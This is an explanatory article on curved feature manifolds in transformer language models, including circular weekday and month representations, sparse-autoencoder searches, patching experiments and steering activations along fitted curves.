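# Curved feature manifolds and representational geometry in transformer language models

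## What does it mean for a language model to store a concept as a curve?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and computes its prediction by changing those lists. We can treat each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Representational geometry studies how these points are arranged. Often, texts that share a property have points that lie further along a particular direction. The points for an ordered concept can also lie along a curve. In several models, the points for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and in at least one model, the points for the number of characters so far in a line of text follow a twisting curve.

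Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, disagree about how much such curves matter. The model might rotate and compare the curves to predict its next word, or they might be by-products of training that no later step uses.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that later work has largely kept. Each token position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, so each number it takes in is a weighted sum of the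 numbers in the stream, and then adds its output back. At any depth, the residual stream is the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far, and a layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list for one token at one layer.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, and heads are the only parts that move information from one token to another. Write $x_i$ for the activation at position $i$. A head computes

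$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

where the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (the QK part) decide where the head looks: they compare the current position with the earlier ones and give a high weight to those that match. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ (the OV part) decide what the head copies from there. In "The meeting moved from Monday to the day after", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "Monday" and copy over the fact that a weekday stood there, and which one.

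The other kind is the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each neuron in the layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's components, applies a nonlinear function that typically maps negative values to about zero, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

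Because the model's layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly, rotating the whole stream and rotating the read and write matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single entry of an activation, such as the 400th, to be meaningful. The rotation preserves distances and angles between activations, which is a good reason to look for meaning in them.

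### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

The standard account of what an activation contains is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it as a sum. Each feature, that is, each property of the input that the model represents, has its own fixed direction $W_f$, and an activation is

$$x = x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \dots$$

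with each coefficient giving the strength of a feature. The best-known evidence is old and comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims in that formula. The first is that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is a sparse sum of features, with only a few present at a time. A circle of weekdays contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 formula, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated separate ideas. On Olah's revised view, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling up. A circle can meet both conditions, since it can lie in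 its own plane alongside other features and its radius can shrink towards zero as the concept becomes less present in the text.

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly inactive, it kept more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature also registers as weak activity in its neighbours. The interference stays low as long as features rarely occur together and a nonlinearity removes the weak activity.

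If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large pile of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write its objective, for an activation $x$, as

$$\min_{W,\,D}\ \|x - zD\|_2^2 + \lambda\, R(z), \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(xW)$$

The rows of $D$ form the dictionary, and each row is an atom, a direction of length one. The list $z$ holds the amount of each atom that goes into the reconstruction, and the ReLU sets negative amounts to zero. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many atoms at once. By mid-2024, Anthropic had a dictionary with 13 million features. Because each atom is a single direction and a curve spans more than one, an SAE has to use several atoms to represent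 a curve.

### Seven weekdays, laid out three ways

A model could represent the day of the week in three natural layouts, which differ in what a later layer can do with little computation.

The first layout uses seven dimensions, giving each day its own direction at right angles to the other six. All pairs of days are equally far apart, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Because each day has its own coordinate, a weighted sum can compute any property of days, even an arbitrary one such as whether the library opens late. A matrix can also represent "one day later" by sending each axis to the next, but it has to specify where each day goes separately. A matrix that scrambled the week would be just as easy to build, because the layout doesn't reflect the order of the days.

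The second puts the days at 0 through 6 along one direction, starting with Monday. A layer can move a day forward by adding a fixed vector, which is about the simplest thing it can do. This fails at Sunday, where adding the vector gives a point past the end of the line instead of Monday. Sunday and Monday are the two most distant points, even though they are a day apart. A single weighted sum with a threshold also can't pick out Wednesday, because any threshold that includes Wednesday also includes every day on one side of it.

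In the third layout, day $k$ sits on a circle of radius one at the angle $360° \times k/7$, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Researchers use the term Fourier feature for a pair of directions that hold the cosine and sine of a quantity with a given period. Two days that are $d$ steps apart are $2\sin(180° \times d/7)$ apart in the plane, so Sunday and Tuesday are equally far from Monday.

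| Layout | Dimensions | Monday to Tuesday | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Sunday | "One day later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven orthogonal directions | 7 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | Swap every axis for the next |
| Points on a line | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Add a fixed vector; fails at Sunday |
| Points on a circle | 2 | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.87 | Rotate by 51.4° |

On the circle, the same rotation moves any day of the week to the next, and applying it three times gives "three days later". A dot product can also pick out a single day. Wednesday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.62 with Tuesday's and Thursday's, and less than zero with every other day's, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Wednesday.

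A fixed matrix can rotate points on the circle only by a fixed angle. If the number of days comes from the text ("in four days", "in nine days"), the angle changes with the input, and the model must add two angles. Since $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, this requires products of coordinates, which no linear map can compute. The attention heads or the MLP neurons must compute them instead.

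Real models use different layouts for different concepts. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared candidate shapes for a range of temporal concepts and found circles for some, lines for others, and clusters for still others.

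### Feature manifolds and their two dimensions

A feature manifold is a low-dimensional shape, often a curve, on which activations lie in the order of a concept's values. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as years with the number of years between them, or dates with the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the calendar. They assume that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously. The shape in the model is therefore connected in the same way as the concept's values. A concept whose values fill an interval gives a curve with two ends, and a cyclical concept gives a loop. Modell and colleagues ordered GPT-2 small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 by their distance along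 the curve from 1900. The resulting order had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true one.

The correspondence determines how the curve joins up but not how it bends. Describing the bending requires two notions of dimension, which Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) define for brain recordings in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space that the shape occupies. Any ring has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle locates each point on it. A flat ring has embedding dimension two, and a ring bent like a twisted rubber band has three or more.

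Modell and colleagues explain why a model would bend a curve into extra dimensions by what later layers can read from it. If $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and the model needs only $z$ itself, a gentle arc is enough. If it also needs $z^2$ or $z^3$, and later layers can take only weighted sums, then those quantities must already vary along directions of their own, and the curve must extend into all of them. The weekdays are another example. On the flat circle, no straight cut separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. In a second plane, where each day advances by three sevenths of a turn, those three days are neighbours and one cut can separate them. With both planes, the shape is still a loop with intrinsic dimension one, but it now spans four dimensions.

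The tradeoff between using few dimensions and keeping values distinct becomes sharper for long ranges of values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out that representing counts from 1 to N on N orthogonal directions wastes dimensions, while a single line can't keep neighbouring counts distinct. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts better than a line does, without needing N dimensions.

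### Tuning curves and place cells

Neuroscientists found this kind of code in the brain decades before language models existed. A tuning curve plots how strongly a cell responds as some variable changes. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) recounts the classic case, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to a cat and found cells in the visual cortex that fired most at one orientation and less and less as the edge turned away from it. Researchers first recorded place cells, which are tuned to location, in the hippocampus of freely moving rodents in the 1970s. A place cell is typically silent until the animal's head enters one region of its surroundings, the cell's place field. Head direction cells respond over a range of about 100° around a preferred heading (Barry and Burgess, 2014, *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*).

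No single one of these cells determines the heading. A cell that fires most at north fires equally at 30° east and 30° west of it, so its firing rate can't distinguish the two. A second cell with a different preferred direction can, and many cells together determine the heading closely.

The firing rates of *n* cells define a point in *n* dimensions, which traces a curve as the encoded variable sweeps through its range. The cells' tuning determines the shape of that curve. In the simplest case, given by Kriegeskorte and Wei, two cells respond to orientation as sine waves 90° out of step, and their joint response traces a circle. Narrower tuning bends the curve more tightly. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, proved that when cells have bell-shaped tuning to a single variable, the number of linear dimensions needed to capture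 most of the variation grows in inverse proportion to the width of the bells.

In language models, SAE features can have the same role as the cells. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to the length of the current line. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters, and another at about 45 to 65. One can describe the same activations as ten overlapping detectors or as one curve, and much of the dispute over feature manifolds is about which description explains more.

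The word "manifold" also came from neuroscience, and people in both fields use it loosely. In mathematics, a manifold must look like ordinary flat space around every point, so a curve that crosses itself is not a manifold, and strictly speaking, neither is a noisy cloud near a curve. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, remarks that the most rigorous mathematicians would not apply the label to what neuroscientists study. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope" for language models, and say they mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. The term is clearly loose for weekdays, since seven points make a curve only if something meaningful lies between them.

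### Finding a shape, and testing whether the model uses it

Researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to see the shape of a set of activations. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Most published pictures of circles and curves plot the first two or three components. Researchers also estimate embedding dimension by counting the components needed to reach some share of the total variation, commonly 80 per cent. De and Chaudhuri's result shows that this count is a poor guide to intrinsic dimension. A flat plot can also hide bends in the components it leaves out.

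A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from activations. Probes take little compute, but they can mislead researchers about the shape of a representation. Gurnee and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line on a curve that winds through six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts that number with an $R^2$ of 0.985, close to the maximum of 1, so a high score does not prove that the count lies along a straight line.

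The more serious problem is that the researcher, not the model, chose the probe's weights. A successful probe proves that the information is present in the activation, but not that any later layer reads it from there. The model may rely on another copy of the same information elsewhere. Jazayeri and Ostojic similarly warn that an experimenter can decode a variable from a brain region even if the brain never uses such a decoder. Engels and colleagues cite an example in a language model, where Hanna and colleagues found that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape in the activations but that this shape plays no causal role.

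To show use, one has to intervene. Patching replaces part of an activation with a value from another run, or with a chosen target, and then lets the model carry on. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku treat a 42-character line as if it had $c$ characters, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

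Even a swap confined to six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. If a patch along a supposed curve doesn't change the output, the model is probably computing the answer another way.

Steering also changes an activation, but moves it gradually along a path, so the path matters. The usual method adds a multiple of one fixed vector, the difference between two averages. On the weekday circle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes through the interior, where there are no weekdays, and its midpoint is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* tests both straight and curved paths in a small network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley and stores the car's position on a curve. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve, the car rolled smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line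 between two positions, the picture broke up, and on some lines the car jumped to a different part of the hill because the line crossed the curve again.

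## Are weekdays and months stored as circles, and is each circle one feature?

The claim that language models store weekdays and months on circles comes from Engels and colleagues at MIT, who were, as far as they knew, the first to find such a shape in a large language model. Other researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where counting starts again at zero after a fixed number, as on a clock. Engels and colleagues found theirs in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which had learned them from ordinary text.

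A circle needs two coordinates, though, and we could also call them two one-dimensional features that happen to be active together. Before claiming that the weekday circle is a single feature, the group had to decide when several dimensions count as one feature.

### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps some inputs to points in $d_f$ dimensions and is inactive on all others. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting these points can split their coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that are either independent of each other or parts of a mixture.

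Independence means that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so knowing one group tells us nothing about the other. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of a place name. The two always occur together, but the paper treats them as independent and so counts them as two features.

In a mixture, the cloud consists of parts that never occur together, and at least one part needs fewer dimensions than the whole:

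$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

Here $w$ is the share of points in the smaller part, and $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is zero in that part. A one-hot code, which gives every value its own axis, is a mixture. If a model had one axis for French tokens and another for German ones, no token would be active on both, and each axis would be its own feature.

Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so the group replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is

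$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations and all ways of splitting the coordinates. A value near zero means that the feature separates into independent parts. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

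This is the largest share of the points that fits in one thin slab. The vector $v$ sets the slab's orientation, $c$ sets its position, and $\epsilon$ sets its relative thickness. The group set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. A large share suggests that the points in the slab form a separate, simpler feature.

Rotating any Gaussian cloud can make its coordinates independent, so its separability index is zero, even though no slab contains more than about 8 per cent of its points. Seven weekdays on seven axes fail on the mixture index because a slab at zero on Monday's axis contains the other six days, or 86 per cent of the points if all days are equally common. Points spread evenly around a circle do well on both indices. However we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, and no slab contains more than about 22 per cent of the points.

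Seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon are a harder case, and closer to what a model has. Their coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information, well above the half a bit that the authors treated as large in their tests on synthetic data. But a straight line passes through any two corners, so under the strict definition the heptagon is a mixture of two days on a line and five elsewhere. It can count as one feature only under the softened score, where its 2/7, or 29 per cent, is not far above the circle's 22. Whether the weekdays form one feature is therefore a matter of degree, and the authors concede that the degree may be subjective.

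They also considered a definition based on computation, under which a subspace would be reducible if its parts could function separately in a task. That would have required a fixed set of prompts for every candidate feature, and they wanted a test they could run on activations without knowing what to look for. The drawback of this test is that a high score doesn't show whether the model uses the shape.

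With this notion of a feature, Engels and colleagues restated the superposition hypothesis. An activation for input $t$ is still a sum of many sparse features, but each may have several dimensions:

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t)$$

Each $f_i$ is irreducible, and each matrix $V_i$ places its feature in a subspace nearly at right angles to the others. The hypothesis also requires features to be statistically independent whenever they are active together, because otherwise they should be counted as a single larger feature.

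Extra dimensions are expensive. In a stream of width $d$, a model can fit at least $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ one-dimensional features if it tolerates an overlap of $\delta$ between them, with $C$ a constant. For features of up to $d_{\max}$ dimensions, the group proved that at least

$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\,e^{C(d/d_{\max}^2)\,\delta^2}$$

will fit. Going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. The true capacity could be far larger, because the upper limit that they proved lies exponentially above this guarantee, and the calculation assumes that every feature has the maximum number of dimensions. If the guarantee is close to the truth, however, a model has good reason to use a second dimension only where a concept needs one.

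### The search through two dictionaries

The group looked for multidimensional features in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If a dictionary has only two atoms for a circle, both must be active on nearly every point of it. If it has many, the atoms spread out around the circle, and neighbouring atoms point in similar directions. Atoms that belong to the same circle should therefore resemble each other, either in when they are active or in where they point. In a test on synthetic data with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space, an SAE with 64 atoms learned atoms that fell into exactly two clusters, one for each plane.

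For GPT-2 small, they took an existing dictionary of roughly 25,000 atoms for layer 7 and proceeded as follows.

1. Sort the atoms into 1,000 clusters according to the angles between them.
2. For one cluster at a time, rebuild each activation from that cluster's atoms alone, skipping activations on which none of them is active.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and project them onto pairs of neighbouring components (first and second, second and third, and so on).
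4. Compute both indices for each flat picture and average them over the pictures.

Researchers found the circles by looking through plots of about 500 clusters by hand, rather than by using the indices. In three clusters, the points lay on a circle in the right order: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The researchers then ranked all 1,000 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$ to check whether these three would also rank highly. The weekdays came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Another way of combining the two indices put them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' rank depends a good deal on the formula.

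The years also lay on a circle, even though 1900 does not follow 1999. A ring in two components is therefore evidence of order, but it does not prove that the concept is cyclical.

In most of these clusters, the circle appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked the feature's strength, which set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues trained their own dictionaries for Mistral 7B. Each had 65,536 atoms, too many for the first clustering method, so the team linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8, of which they inspected about 2,000. The weekdays and months appeared again, with extra points for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January.

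They found no other clearly irreducible feature with an obvious meaning in Mistral. Two concepts from 2,000 clusters is little evidence for a general hypothesis about how models represent things, and they did not know why they found so few. They may have failed to recognize meaningful shapes among the high scorers, most such features may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may have been too crude. They suggest grouping atoms by how often they are active together as well as by angle. There may also be few such features to find.

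### Replacing the day at the input

To test whether a model uses its circles, the group wrote 49 prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of a day and a number from one to seven, and 144 similar prompts for months. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month above every other day or month.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
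|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing at random | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for both concepts but does no better than chance at weekday and month arithmetic, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models failed when the same problems were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

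Mistral and Llama make different kinds of mistakes on the weekday task. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers were one month too early. These look like small slips along an ordered scale. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers, 11 were Tuesday and 7 were Thursday, almost regardless of the question, which looks more like a bias towards certain words.

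Engels and colleagues then patched the circle itself at the token that names the starting day. They reduced the activations at that token to their top five principal components and fitted a linear probe $P$ to map the reduced activations for day $\alpha$, numbered from 0 to 6, as close as possible to $\text{circle}(\alpha)$, the day's point on a unit circle with the seven weekdays evenly spaced.

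To change the day to $\alpha'$, they replaced the activation with

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^{T}P^{+}\left(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts, $W$ projects onto the five components, and $P^{+}$ converts a position on the circle back into those components. Everything outside the circle's plane takes its average value. After the patch, the activation contains two numbers about the day and nothing else, and those two numbers come from a formula, not from another run of the model. If Monday becomes Thursday in "Two days from Monday is", the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

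The group scored each patch by subtracting the new answer's logit (the raw score before the softmax) from the original answer's, so a more negative result meant the patch worked better. They made 294 patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months and compared them with three baselines: copying in all five components from a prompt with the new day, copying in the whole activation, and replacing the whole activation with the average.

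In the early layers, the two-dimensional patch had almost the same effect as copying in the whole activation, and it usually worked better than copying all five components. The evidence was strongest for weekdays. The effect dropped off at layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the last token. After that, a change at the original token comes too late to affect the output.

The group also moved the activation to points where no weekday lies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at distances up to twice the circle's radius from the centre, and recorded the model's top answer at each point. The answer depended on the angle, so a point halfway to the centre on Thursday's side still had the same effect as Thursday.

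All of these patches used a probe that the researchers had fitted to labelled days, so they repeated the test with the plane from their SAE search, which they had found without reference to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, this plane did slightly worse than the ordinary probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58. But when they reused both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE plane did better, reaching −2.32, while the ordinary probe left the old and new answers about level, at 0.029. The comparison covers one model and one task, but it makes it much less likely that the circle is an artefact of probe fitting.

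These experiments show that later layers can read the day from the plane alone. They do not measure how much an unedited model relies on the plane, because the averaging step erases any other copy of the day that the model might have used. They also do not show what the model does with the day after reading it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a circle at the same token in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that the model adds in base 10 rather than rotating the circle.

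### In what sense a circle is linear

Engels and colleagues released *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* in May 2024, then changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear" in the title of the ICLR 2025 version. The change matters because a flat circle is compatible with everything that most researchers want from linearity.

Chris Olah's note for Anthropic, published between the two versions in response to the first, explains what the linearity requirement allows. If a feature gets stronger by scaling, every point on the circle lies on a ray from zero. Moving outward along Tuesday's ray strengthens the representation of Tuesday, and only a change of angle can change the day. GPT-2's cones fit this description, and the angle test on Mistral gave the expected result.

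Rays also explain why older methods still work. Training a linear probe for Tuesday, or adding a Tuesday vector to steer the model, involves only one ray, which is an ordinary direction. Olah concludes that most interpretability research could accept multidimensional features with little change, but that "it's back to the drawing board" if mathematical linearity fails.

Such failures can occur, at least in small networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. A GRU is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps everything in a single state vector, so that vector has to store both the symbols and their positions.

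A linear solution would give each position its own subspace. The smallest networks did something else. As they read, they gradually closed the gates that control how much of each new symbol enters the state, so each symbol went in at a smaller scale than the one before. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for instance, the sequence *b, d, a* would become

$$h = 1\cdot e_b + 0.1\cdot e_d + 0.01\cdot e_a$$

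where $e_b$ is the direction for *b*, and so on. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the largest component, *b*, and receives it back as its next input. It can then subtract *b* from the state, which leaves *d* as the largest. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

This breaks the scaling rule. In the onion, $e_d$ at a tenth of the strength means that *d* is in a different position, whereas a point at half the radius of the weekday circle still represents the same day, only more weakly. No fixed direction isolates the second symbol, because every direction passes through all the layers.

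To test the explanation, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one symbol in the stored sequence. For the onion, they added the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a scale fitted for each position $j$, mainly an exponential term $g\gamma^{\,j}$. For the linear alternatives, they searched for a subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and swapped its contents with those from another sequence. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended sequence.

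| Size of the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The onion edit works at every size, even in large networks that have usable subspaces, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network stores an onion. The stronger evidence is that both linear edits fail in the two smallest networks. The search method doesn't explain this failure, since it found subspaces in networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. Probes designed to read the whole sequence from the state at once also failed on the 64-dimensional networks, while a probe that removed the layers one at a time decoded it almost perfectly.

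The network probably uses an onion because it has too few dimensions to do otherwise. Giving every symbol in every position its own direction would take nearly 300 directions in a state with 64 dimensions, while the onion needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models are short of dimensions too, but they did not test any transformers, and an onion is useful only when the network needs its contents in a fixed order. Their result refutes the claim that networks must store everything linearly, but it gives no reason to doubt that the weekday circle is linear in Olah's sense.

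However, linearity does not determine whether the circle is one feature. If every point on the circle has its own ray, the algebra is the same whether we describe the circle as one two-dimensional feature or as a collection of one-dimensional ones. In the note for Anthropic, Olah proposes continuity as a reason to prefer describing it as one feature. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between days would have meanings that a list of seven directions would omit.

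Mistral's "weekend" point is a hint that the circle is continuous, and Engels and colleagues found another: "very late on Monday" lands slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this reading of the time-of-day shift and argue that the models they studied have seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. If they are right, Olah's criterion favours counting seven related features rather than one, even though the circle scores well on both statistical indices.

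## Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday circle?

The weekday circle in a published plot is drawn from seven average activations, one for each day. The researcher adds the curve that joins them, and most of that curve runs through regions where nobody has observed an activation. Activations there might represent intermediate values, such as midnight between Monday and Tuesday, or uncertainty about which of the two days it is, but there may also be no activations there. Gupta and colleagues call the circle continuous only if ordinary inputs produce activations between the days and those activations affect later layers as an intermediate value would.

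Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the days sat at the corners of a heptagon in their plots, with nothing between neighbours. They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the plain weekday names. The early version of each day moved towards the day before and the late version towards the day after, and "morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. The plot is suggestive, but we can't tell from it whether a phrase unrelated to time would move the activation just as far, or whether any later layer uses the shift.

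### One curve for activations, another for outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the circle by moving activations along it and watching the output. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, at layer 28 of 32. They then grouped the questions by correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both went in the Wednesday group, and averaged the activations in each group. They reduced the seven averages to 64 principal components and fitted a periodic cubic spline through them, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces.

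They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each question they took the probabilities of the seven days as the next token and put all remaining probability into an eighth class, "other". They compared two such distributions $p$ and $q$ by their Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\|_2$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcome. Going from certainty about Monday to an even split between Monday and Tuesday covers a distance of 0.54. After taking square roots, one can treat distributions as points in ordinary space and fit a spline through their averages too. When the model answers Wednesday, most of the leftover probability goes to neighbouring days, so the outputs also form a loop in calendar order.

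The group repeated this for months, and for letters of the alphabet and ages from 10 to 100, whose curves have two ends. They then compared the distance between pairs of values along the activation curve with the distance along the output curve. The correlation between the two distances was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for letters and ages. It was much lower when they measured the activation distances in a straight line.

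The highest correlations are less impressive than they look, and the interventions are better evidence. For letters and ages, the researchers drew both curves through the values in their known order, so distance along each curve grows with the number of steps. If the steps are roughly equal in length, distances along the two curves will correlate closely even if the curves have quite different shapes.

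### Steering along the curve and across it

To move the model from one answer to another, Wurgaft and colleagues tried two paths between the average activations $h_0$ and $h_1$:

$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the two positions on the fitted curve, and $s$ maps a position to an activation. The researchers took 50 points along each path, put each point's activation into the model, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions.

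Along the curve, probability passed from each value to its neighbour. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which presents the same work for a general audience, includes a demonstration in which a move from Monday to Friday passes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, tokens that are not days were sometimes more probable than any day.

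The group measured how far each path strayed from normal outputs by summing the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\log(1-d_H^2)$, from each of its 50 points to the nearest point of the output curve. They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with a straight line between two averages and using an optimizer to adjust the activations until the outputs followed the output curve. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve, although the optimization did not require this. The last two columns of the table give the share of each path's variation that the activation curve accounts for ($R^2$).

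| Task | Distance correlation: curve | Straight | Straying from normal outputs: curve | Straight | $R^2$: optimized path | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve strayed about 2.8 times less on average, but the path wasn't the only difference between the two methods. Curved steering changed only the 64 components in which the curve lies and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering overwrote the whole activation. Some of the odd outputs on the straight path may therefore come from lost information about the prompt. The backward experiment doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion, though only moderately for ages.

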